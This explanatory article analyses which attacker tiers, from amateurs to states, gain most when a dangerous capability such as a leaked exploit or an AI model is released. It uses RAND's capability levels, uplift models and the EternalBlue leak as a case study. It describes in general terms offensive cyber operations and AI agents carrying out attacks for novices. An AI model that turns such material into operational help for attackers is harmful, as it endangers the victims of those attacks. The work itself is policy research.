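# Which attackers gain most when a dangerous capability is released

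## What are actor tiers, uplift and capability releases?

A capability release is any event that makes a capability available to people who lacked it, such as a leak of secret files, the publication of a method, a product launch or the posting of an AI model for download. What each attacker gains from a release depends on what it could already do, what it could have got elsewhere, and conversion, the work of turning access into a working operation.

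An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a state intelligence agency and a lone fraudster download the same exploit for a widely used email server on the same day. The agency probably has other ways into that server, and it has analysts, translators and a list of ministries whose mail it wants to read. The fraudster had no way in before, so the exploit changes a great deal for him, but he has no list of targets, cannot easily tell a valuable mailbox from a dull one, and may fail to get the code running. Which of them gains more depends on how we sort attackers, what baseline we measure the gain against, and whether we count break-ins or damage.

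### RAND's five levels

An actor tier is a group of attackers with similar skill, money and organisation. A widely used set of tiers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, on how AI companies could protect their models from theft. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The last column below gives an attack that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models at each level.

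| Level | People and time | Budget per operation | Who runs such operations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Phishing emails that trick a company's staff |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
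| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | Ransomware against a company |
| OC4, standard operation by a leading institution | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Sabotage of critical infrastructure |
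| OC5, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, a handful of times | Espionage with malware that keeps changing form |

The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. An attacker's level depends on its resources, and the titles are only illustrations. The budget ceiling rises unevenly, by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 from OC2 to OC3, 10 from OC3 to OC4 and 100 from OC4 to OC5.

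RAND also asked experts how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed with a given technique against an average technology company with ordinary security. The scores run from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). For attacks on flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the victim has not patched, the scores from OC1 to OC5 are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. For finding and exploiting a single zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, they are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. For having a steady supply of zero-days ("at scale"), they are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5.

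So one leaked zero-day gives an amateur something he had little chance of producing, while an OC4 operation could very likely have found its own. A whole arsenal would help even OC3 groups, which score only 2 there. These scores are rough averages of expert opinion about one kind of crime, the theft of AI models, and the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state levels.

### Operations, actors and the three bands

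RAND's scale classifies operations, but later risk models apply it to actors. Murray and colleagues explicitly define an OC3 actor as one that would perform at most OC3-level operations. This shortcut is convenient but can mislead, because capable actors also run simpler operations. RAND's OC1 includes experienced hackers who use the same attack on every target, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year while reserving OC5 for a handful of priorities. A state agency that sends cheap phishing emails is a top-level actor running a low-level operation, so a release that makes phishing cheaper helps that agency as well as amateurs. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) adapt the scale into five attacker tiers for a model of harm. They warn that these tiers are not equivalent to RAND's, which describe people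 stealing from AI companies rather than people using AI tools to attack third parties.

Other schemes classify attackers differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute grades cyber tasks by the expertise each one needs, from technical non-experts through experienced practitioners to nation-states, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends a similar scale as a proxy for real-world risk. AI companies mostly write their own ad hoc descriptions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found attackers described as "professional hackers", "well-resourced state actors" or "a moderately skilled actor", and in several policies not described at all. The company Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing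 power. This attacker does not fit RAND's scale, having the headcount of OC1 but the budget of OC3. Zhang proposes profiling attackers on six attributes (technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time). This is more accurate, but the attributes are hard to determine from a real incident, where investigators may not even know who the attacker was.

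Three bands are about as fine a division as the evidence allows when comparing gains across very different cases. The low band, OC1 and OC2, covers amateurs, lone fraudsters and individual professionals. The middle band, OC3, covers ransomware groups and weaker state programmes. RAND does not list states at OC3, but a state programme that can commit only ten professionals and $1 million to an operation meets the definition. The top band is OC4 and OC5.

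Real groups do not always fit neatly into one tier. A government that hires an OC3 criminal group gives it money, a list of targets and protection from arrest, which puts the group somewhere between the middle and top tiers. A poor country's cyber programme is not necessarily weak. RAND repeats an allegation that North Korea spends between 10 and 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, or roughly $400 million to $800 million. A disgruntled employee has few resources but a great deal of access, and RAND places such insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate.

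Capabilities also move between tiers after a release. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief who steals a recipe for training AI has little use for it without the necessary computing power, data and engineers, but can sell it to somebody who has them.

The bands also differ in how visible they are. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any count of public incidents will therefore make the top band look less active than it is.

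### Uplift

Uplift is what an actor can do with the released capability beyond what that actor could have done without it. Only one of these situations ever happens, so an estimate of uplift depends on what resources one assumes the actor would have without the release. Company policies differ in what they assume. Among the definitions that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, one compares a group that has an AI model with a group that does not. Amazon's definition is stricter and counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

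The stricter baseline is better for a release decision, because an attacker who is denied one tool will look for a substitute. He can build, steal or buy an equivalent, or use a rival's product. A model that looks very helpful compared with a search engine may add almost nothing compared with last month's competing model. The baseline also changes over time. If an agency would have had an equivalent within three months, the release gave it a head start of at most three months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) formalizes this with a rate λ at which each class of actor finds an adequate substitute.

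Uplift comes in four kinds:

- **New attackers.** People who could not attack before now can. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI agents of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.
- **More attacks per attacker.** A fraudster who wrote ten convincing emails a day sends a thousand.
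- **A higher chance of success.** The same number of attempts yields more break-ins.
- **Harder targets.** A crew that used to rob small firms can take on a bank.

The usual arithmetic of risk shows how these fit together. If a tier has *A* attackers, each making *n* attempts a year, with a probability *p* of success and average damage *h* per success, then its expected annual harm is

*H* = *A* × *n* × *p* × *h*.

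New attackers raise *A*, busier attackers raise *n* and better attacks raise *p*. Harder targets mostly raise *h*, but may also lower *p*, since a bank defends itself better than a dentist does. Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the ratio of *p* with AI to *p* without it, and "volume uplift" as the same ratio for the product *A* × *n*. Merging *A* and *n* makes sense for a defender, who only sees more attacks arriving, but it makes tiers harder to compare, because a doubling of attacks could mean twice as many amateurs or the same few syndicates working twice as fast. They give no formula for "target uplift" and instead compare how attacks on small and large victims change.

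Their own results give a first, weak indication of how the four kinds fall across tiers. Among nine scenarios, OC1 phishing had the largest proportional rise in risk from the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between attacker level and uplift, no single factor that drove the rise in every scenario, and no clear sign of ransomware groups moving up to larger victims. Most of the numbers came from a language model simulating cybersecurity experts, with one human expert screening its answers, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which the UK institute commissioned, describes a significant gap in understanding of how the risk spreads across attackers, particularly those below expert level.

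### Three answers to "who gains most?"

Even with perfect data on uplift, "who gains most?" could mean three things: which tier's typical member gains most, which tier gains most in total, or which tier's gain adds the most harm. The invented numbers below show how much the answers can differ. They give the extra successful break-ins by each tier in the year after an exploit leaks.

| Band | Attackers | Extra break-ins per attacker | Extra break-ins in total | Damage per break-in | Added harm |
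|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Middle | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | $1 million | $2 billion |
| Top | 10 | 30 | 300 | $1 million | $300 million |

The state agencies gain most per actor, the amateurs gain most as a group, and the ransomware crews do most of the damage. The claim that the leak "mainly helps" one of the three could therefore be true of any of them, depending on the measure.

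The per-actor answer also depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or a difference. If each agency was already managing 300 break-ins a year, 30 more is a rise of 10 percent. If the average amateur managed one every ten years, an extra 0.2 a year triples his rate. The amateur therefore gains more as a ratio, even though the agency adds more break-ins. Murray and colleagues report ratios, which make the gain look larger for attackers who started from almost nothing. The harm column counts money, which is a poor measure of what top-band attackers are often after. For example, the theft of a list of informants may cause no company any financial loss.

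### Kinds of release and which ones can be withdrawn

Releases differ in who decides on them and in whether anybody can undo them. A leak happens against the owner's will. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Publication is deliberate, as when a researcher posts an exploit, but it is just as irreversible once others have copies. Whether an exploit is leaked or published, the software's maker can fix the flaw, which makes the exploit less useful but doesn't remove the copies. The fix works only where people install it, which is why RAND's experts gave even amateurs a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with flaws that already had a fix.

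Selling a capability is a partial form of release because the seller keeps some control over it. Sellers of commodity malware (malicious software that users buy, rent or copy instead of writing their own) can stop updates and cut off rented services, but they cannot delete copies already on buyers' computers.

With hosted access, people use an AI model through its provider's servers, so the provider can still tighten filters, monitor use, revoke accounts or shut the system down, as Zhang sets out. It cannot take back an exploit that the model has already written for someone. Providers can also limit who gets access at first. Under trusted access, they admit only users whose identity and purpose they have checked. In a defender-first window, they give selected defenders the capability before the public.

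Open weights are the other extreme. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters, run them privately, remove the safety training and share copies, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. The developer can't patch those copies, so the only fix is to repair whatever the model might be used to attack. But even an irreversible release may not help everyone at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* allows for a lag between the posting of weights and their effective use, since an actor can't use a very large model without access to the hardware to run it. An agency may already own that hardware, while a fraudster has to rent it or wait for somebody to offer the model as a service.

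## Why would releasing a capability that states already have mainly help criminals?

Releasing a capability adds nothing for an attacker who already has it. A common argument about hacking tools and AI models is that the leading states already have these capabilities, so a release mostly helps criminals with few resources.

James Lewis applies the argument to AI in *The Myths of Mythos*, a 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. Mythos is an Anthropic AI model that can find software flaws, chain several together and write exploits for them. Lewis sorts attackers into three classes. The first is a few leading cyber powers, including Russia, China, the US, the UK and Israel, which have had similar capabilities for some time, though at a higher price. The second is advanced criminal groups, mainly Russian-speaking, which can probably match some of what those states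 do and will use such a model to cut costs and attack more. The third is all other attackers, who lack the people and money to exploit software flaws at all. Lewis expects this third class to benefit most.

### The premises

In general form the argument runs as follows.

1. The leading states have the capability already, or soon will, with or without the release.
2. Attackers with few resources lack the capability and have no substitute for it.
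3. The release gives both groups the same thing.
4. So most of the capability that the release adds goes to the attackers with few resources.

"Mainly helps criminals" is loose shorthand for "mainly helps the low band", since the conclusion is about attackers' resources rather than whether they are criminals. Lewis's "everyone else" includes countries that have no dedicated hacking units but excludes the most successful criminals, so the low band may include some governments.

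The premises also don't cover attackers between amateurs and states, such as big ransomware groups. Lewis treats these groups much like states, as already good enough. Someone who thinks they still lack a great deal can accept every premise and still believe that they gain more than amateurs do.

"The same thing" is also ambiguous. Everyone who downloads an exploit gets identical code, but the argument holds only if the code is about equally useful to all of them, which is a much stronger claim.

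### Earlier versions of the argument

The parts of the argument predate Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-generating model, GPT-2, and held back the largest versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied that malicious actors could easily build their own, and two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to prove it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to work out when that reply is right.

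In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, an attacker has "counterfactual possession" of knowledge if they would have got it without the publication, by discovering it, learning it from other attackers or reading it in another paper. "Absorption and application capacity" is the ability to understand the knowledge and use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and by default it lies between the least and most capable attackers.

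The zone depends on what is released. Some exploit code takes so little skill to run that the zone extends down to "script kiddies", the hackers' term for people who use tools they could not write. Other knowledge is so hard to discover that only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce it. In this "Einstein case", the zone extends up to very capable attackers, because even they could not have found the knowledge themselves. A single AI publication can contain several kinds of knowledge. The scientific insight helps attackers near the top. The code helps weaker attackers, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper, and the trained weights help anybody who cannot afford to train the model.

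The claim that low-resource attackers gain most therefore holds only when what is released is close to ready to run. In the GPT-2 debate, people worried about state disinformation campaigns, though states might well have had researchers who could build such a model. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this doesn't make publication harmless, because one has to consider all wrongdoers instead of "cherry-picking the most capable actors".

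Their most contestable proposal was that researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory publishes because it expects another to, the substitute exists only because they all reasoned the same way. But when a single laboratory is predicting what its own release will change, the other group's paper matters as much as any other substitute.

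Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the same comparison to open-weight AI models. They asked about "marginal risk", the risk that such a model adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources; describe the existing risk; describe the existing defences; look for evidence of added risk; assess how easily defenders could respond; and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

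Two examples from Kapoor and colleagues show why the attacker's starting point matters. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws. Sophisticated attackers had long had automated tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That was reasonable in February 2024, but the models available then were far weaker than those of 2026. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Skilled Photoshop users could already make such pictures, but once somebody had adapted an image model to the purpose, people without those skills could make them easily, in some cases on a phone. This fits the argument about states and criminals, with Photoshop experts in the place of the states.

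Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a rule for deciding on releases. It includes no method for weighing benefits against added risk, or for counting what the public loses when a developer withholds a model.

### A formula for each tier's gain

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey turns the argument into a short formula. Let *q* be how useful the released capability is to an actor. If λ, the actor's yearly rate of finding a substitute, stays constant, the chance that the actor has found one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). A release raises that chance to 1, so the actor's expected gain at time *t* is

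*q* × [1 − (1 − e^(−λ*t*))] = *q* × e^(−λ*t*).

An actor who already has the capability gains nothing from its release, while one who would never find a substitute gains all of *q*. If the release is equally useful to two actors, the one who would take longer to find a substitute gains more, which Commey calls "asymmetric empowerment".

Commey's model includes sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. The table below adapts it to the three attacker bands, one year after a release. The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ. The middle band's λ is Commey's illustrative figure for sophisticated adversaries, and the other numbers are invented.

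| Band | λ | Average wait | Gain if *q* = 1 for all | *q* after conversion | Gain after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 3 months | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 13 months | 0.387 | 0.6 | 0.232 |
| Low | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.951 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

If everybody can use the capability equally well, the low band gains by far the most, as the argument claims. If weaker attackers convert it less well, the middle band gains most. If the top states lack the capability and would need two years on average to get it, their λ is 0.5 and they gain 0.607, more than either of the other bands gains after conversion. The same formula gives all three answers, depending on the values of *q* and λ, so the dispute is about those values.

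At these rates, the low band gains more than the middle band only if the capability is at least 41 percent as useful to an amateur as to a ransomware crew. The figure in the conversion column is 17 percent.

Which attackers gain most also depends on how long after the release one measures. With the conversion figures in the table, the top band has the largest gain for the first two months, because even a state that needs only three months to catch up benefits from the head start. The middle band leads from then until about two years after the release. After that the low band leads, since most of the others would have found a substitute by then and the amateurs still would not. Two analysts could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about who gains most because they are considering different periods.

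The formula's results depend on simplifying assumptions. A constant λ means that an actor still searching is equally likely to find a substitute in any given month, however long it has already searched. Access is all or nothing, so the formula leaves out the benefit of getting a cheaper or better version of something an actor already has. Commey presents his figures as illustrative and lists quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute and how much harm would come from attackers who could get the capability only through a public release.

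### Do the leading states already have it?

Outsiders can rarely check whether states already have a capability, because intelligence agencies do not publish lists of what they can do. Lewis writes only that the major signals-intelligence nations have "likely" had capabilities like those of Mythos for years.

Events in late 2026 suggest that there are at least some dangerous AI capabilities that states do not already have. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal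 it. Those officials presumably thought China did not already have the same results. They may be wrong about China, but a leak of this work could well help a leading state more than any criminal, who would also have to pay for the computing power.

The same episode shows how quickly a well-resourced organisation can find a substitute. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, so a state with enough mathematicians and computers might find them too.

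The premise also covers capabilities that states "soon will" have, but "soon" is a much weaker claim than "already", at least for anybody who worries about the next few months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If Chinese agencies had to wait for Chinese models to catch up, and the wait averaged seven months, their λ would be about 1.7. A release today would then still be worth 65 percent of *q* to them after three months and 18 percent after a year. The true wait could be shorter, since an agency can also steal a model.

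Even a state that has the capability may want a version that takes less labour. Lewis concedes that tools like Mythos will let America's main opponents be more aggressive and attack more targets, but he expects few additional losses, for two reasons. First, these states already break into most of what they want, so they have little left to gain. China, for example, has hacked tens of millions of household devices. Second, the major powers avoid destructive attacks outside wartime because they fear escalation, and a better tool does not change that. Both reasons are plausible, but they are separate from the claim that states already have the capability. If state hackers have not yet broken into some valuable targets because doing so takes too much labour, a tool that reduces that labour could matter to them a great deal.

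### Do low-resource attackers really have no substitute?

Criminals often get help from AI with ordinary hacking. Underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI attack tools and AI-generated ransomware that require less skill, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two commercial models, although he seemed to have little skill and left his own CV on a machine he was attacking from. By June 2026, Uren writes, he could have done the same with a free model running on his own computer.

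The premise looks stronger for the newest capabilities. The open-weight model Kimi 2.5 came close to the leading commercial models of its time on structured security tasks, but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. Commey reports July 2026 figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. So an amateur can probably download last year's capability but has to wait for this month's, and longer still if he lacks the hardware to run it.

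Free substitutes reduce how much attackers gain from a release more than they change which attackers gain most. In Commey's model, the rates for independent routes add up, so a public substitute that arrives after six months on average adds 2 to every band's λ. This cuts all the gains in the table by the same factor, about seven. With equal *q*, the low band's gain falls from 0.951 to 0.129 and the middle band's from 0.387 to 0.052, so the low band still gains most. A developer who followed Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ignore rival publications would use the larger figures.

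### Is a release equally useful to everybody?

This is the weakest of the premises. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, grades how much AI would help three groups of attackers over two years. The grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant.

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, organised crime, firms that sell to states | Less-skilled hackers and activists |
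|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Getting the data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

These forecasts by intelligence analysts concern models that are now obsolete, but they suggest that how much amateurs gain depends on the task. The analysts expected the less-skilled group to gain more than the others in researching targets and phishing, as much as the others in getting data out, and nothing in moving through a network. A release that writes better phishing emails would therefore have a high *q* for amateurs, while one that helps an intruder move from machine to machine would have a *q* near zero for them. The phrase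 "from a low base" also calls for caution, since attackers who start with very little ability can improve a lot and still have little.

The NCSC's later assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), found a larger advantage for states. It expected that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. It also expected skilled criminals to sell AI-enabled tools as a service. An amateur who buys such a tool would have a higher *q* because the seller has already done the hard part of the conversion.

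The two rival views both depend on which attackers can turn a capability into successful attacks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argues that mid-level groups gain most, partly because less skilled users often cannot spot the mistakes in what an AI model gives them. The argument that states gain most relies more on money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned that the growing cost of running the most capable models may favour well-resourced attackers, who can afford to use them against high-value targets.

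More capable AI agents weaken the CSIS objection, because an agent can run its own code, detect failures and try again. In the tests by Sperisen and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent followed instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge to carry out attacks, and a human did little more than deal with stuck processes. If this also holds for real targets, the low band's *q* is rising, and the original argument gets stronger with each generation of models. The cost objection would remain, since a novice still has to pay for the agent's computing time.

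### What the argument predicts

The argument makes three predictions, which the history of past releases can test.

New low-tier attackers should appear after the release. This happened when hacking tools written by others spread. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (2026) recounts that the number of potential attackers grew once people no longer needed to understand computers to attack them. Finding a released tool almost only among groups that were already active would count against the prediction, as would finding that newcomers tried it and mostly failed. A rise in amateur attacks would support the prediction only if it exceeded the existing trend and came from new attackers rather than existing ones switching tools.

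Releasing a capability that the leading states already have should change their operations little. A state might still use the released tool to keep its own tools secret or to save money, which would be consistent with this prediction. The prediction would be wrong if states started reaching targets they could not reach before, or ran many more successful operations than they otherwise would have. Most state operations stay secret, so a lack of public cases is only weak support for the prediction. An agency rebuilding its operations around a leaked tool would be stronger evidence, but against the prediction, because an agency that already had something as good would have little reason to do so.

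The low band should do most of the added harm, though this prediction goes beyond the premises, which concern capability and not damage. In the version of the example where all attackers have the same *q*, the low band gains about two and a half times as much capability per attacker as the middle band. If a typical middle-band attacker does more than two and a half times as much damage with each unit of capability as a low-band attacker, the middle band adds more harm when the two bands are equally large. Amateurs could then add more harm only by being more numerous. Lewis's forecast partly supports the prediction. He expects the low-resource class to benefit most and cybercrime to surge, but the new targets that trouble him most are banks, and there he has advanced criminals in mind. The prediction would be wrong if a few ransomware crews or a single state operation did more damage with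 a released tool than all the newcomers together, even if the newcomers carried out nearly all of the attacks.

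## Who benefited when state hacking tools leaked?

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that appeared to come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the US security company Symantec, the group first released samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It then published a large final cache, which CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, dates to 14 April 2017. Anyone could then download code written by one of the world's most capable agencies, so the leak is a nearly ideal test of the argument that such releases mainly help attackers with few resources.

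The most famous tool in the final cache was EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, a month before the leak. EternalBlue was therefore no longer a zero-day when it leaked, but many computers still lacked the fix.

### Why EternalBlue took little skill to reuse

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. An attacker who can reach this service can run any code on the computer, without a password or anyone clicking a link. This makes the exploit suitable for a worm, a program that finds other computers with the same flaw and copies itself onto them, where each copy does the same. If the number of infected computers doubles every round, one infection becomes more than 300,000 in 19 rounds.

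The hard part is writing an exploit that works reliably, and the leak supplied one. Someone reusing it has to add a payload, the code that does the damage or makes the money, but needs no list of targets and no convincing emails. The worm also moves through a victim's network by itself, a stage where the NCSC expected AI to be no help to less-skilled hackers. Turning a capability into an attack is usually the amateur's biggest problem, and here that work was mostly done already. This release should therefore have favoured low-skilled attackers, if any release does.

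### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom, and reached more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017). The UK's National Health Service was among the worst-hit victims. The outbreak slowed when a programmer found and used a "kill switch" in the code. Estimates of the damage are vague. A senior official quoted in the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* put it at hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not billions", while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts it in the billions.

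In December 2017 the White House (2017) blamed North Korea, with the support of the UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. The following year, the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, alleging that he belonged to the Lazarus Group, a government-sponsored hacking team. North Korea has repeatedly denied responsibility.

NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data, followed on 27 June 2017. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, with billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. Like the UK before it, the White House blamed the Russian military. Russia denied it. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) gives losses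 of nearly $1 billion for three victims: a Pennsylvania hospital system, a FedEx subsidiary and a large US drug company. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost another $300 million, and cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If that percentage refers to money, these four victims' losses alone imply a worldwide total of more than $6 billion. But it may well refer to infected computers, in which case it is little help in estimating the cost.

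According to several governments, states carried out the two costliest known attacks that used the leaked tools. This fits poorly with the prediction that states would gain little. It is less clear how much the tools added to either state's capability, which is a separate question from how much harm the state did with them.

North Korea's Lazarus Group was already using WannaCry before the leak, so its attacks with and without the leaked exploit can be compared unusually directly. Symantec found an earlier version in a small number of targeted attacks in February, March and April 2017, with code almost identical to the May version. The main difference, SecurityWeek reported, was that the May version spread using EternalBlue. The attackers seem to have placed the earlier versions on networks by hand, according to The Hill's *Symantec increasingly confident ransomware attack linked to North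 Korea*. Once it had the leaked exploit, the same group with nearly the same ransomware went from a handful of victims to hundreds of thousands of computers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the group may also have decided to attack more widely in May, but it could hardly have infected 300,000 computers by hand.

The extra reach brought WannaCry's makers little money. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, told reporters that paying the ransom did not unlock victims' computers and that people stopped paying once word got out. US prosecutors allege that the same group had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, using carefully targeted emails and fraudulent bank messages. That slow, skilled operation against one target earned far more than WannaCry, which hit 150 countries. Whether WannaCry failed depends on what its makers wanted. Bossert thought they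 aimed to cause havoc and that the money was a side benefit, while Symantec thought the attacks looked more like ordinary cybercrime than a state campaign.

Russia's gain is harder to estimate. According to the indictment, the GRU unit behind NotPetya had already used malware to attack Ukraine's power grid, finance ministry and treasury in 2015 and 2016, causing blackouts. A unit with those abilities may have had its own way of spreading malware through Windows networks, or could have developed one. It might still have preferred a public exploit, which wouldn't point to any particular country. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to reach others, including some that had the Microsoft fix, so it would have done some damage without EternalBlue, but nobody knows how much.

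NotPetya also weakens James Lewis's point that major powers avoid destructive attacks outside wartime. It does not strictly refute him, because Russia was already in conflict with Ukraine. But the worm spread far beyond Ukraine, which shows that a state can do great harm to countries it is not at war with, even if it did not choose to attack them. A hospital system in Pennsylvania, for example, lost access to critical computer systems for about a week.

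### What criminals did with the same tools

Symantec wrote in 2019 that many attackers rushed to use the leaked tools. Some of the quickest were criminals who install cryptocurrency miners, which use a victim's computer to earn digital money for the attacker. A miner called Adylkuzz was spreading through EternalBlue by early May 2017, before WannaCry. Its victims often noticed only that their computers had slowed down. By early 2018 another mining operation, Smominru, had infected over half a million Windows machines, more than the usual figure for WannaCry. The security company Proofpoint estimated that Smominru's operators had made roughly $3 million.

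Other criminals added EternalBlue to malware they already had. In September 2017 the operators of Retefe, a banking trojan (malware that steals from people's online bank accounts), began using EternalBlue to move between computers inside a victim's network. Some ransomware groups later did the same.

These cases fit the argument better than WannaCry and NotPetya do. The criminals could not have written EternalBlue, which gave them access to a huge number of machines. But the operators of an established banking trojan already had experience, and running half a million infected computers takes more organisation than a lone amateur usually has. Most of the criminals we can identify belong near the top of the low band or in the middle band.

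### Some rivals already had the tools

This is a rare case where outsiders can partly check the premise that leading states already have a capability before it is released. Symantec found that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Buckeye was using some tools from the Equation Group (the security industry's name for the NSA-linked hackers) more than a year before the final leak. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*, researchers have tied Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security.

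On 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, a backdoor (a program that keeps a way into a computer open) that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. An hour later, Buckeye attacked a school or university in Belgium. It installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two flaws that were zero-days at the time. The leaked NSA exploits also used one of these flaws. They did not use the other, which Microsoft fixed only in March 2019, after Symantec had reported it.

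How Buckeye got DoublePulsar remains unknown. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded an attack on a network by the NSA-linked Equation Group and rebuilt the tool from what it captured. Given the technical evidence, Symantec considered theft from a poorly secured NSA server or a leak by an insider less likely. Buckeye never used the framework that the Equation Group used to manage its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of them.

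If Symantec's guess is right, a state that uses an exploit against a capable rival risks giving the rival a copy. This is also a form of release, but it helps only attackers skilled enough to reconstruct a tool from traces of its use. A state that the NSA often targets would also have a higher λ than an equally skilled state that the NSA does not target.

In 2021, the Israeli security company Check Point reported that APT31, another Chinese-linked group, had a copy of a different Equation Group exploit, which gives an intruder fuller control of a Windows computer. APT31 had built its version, which Check Point named Jian, by 2014 and was using it by 2015, about two years before the Shadow Brokers published the original.

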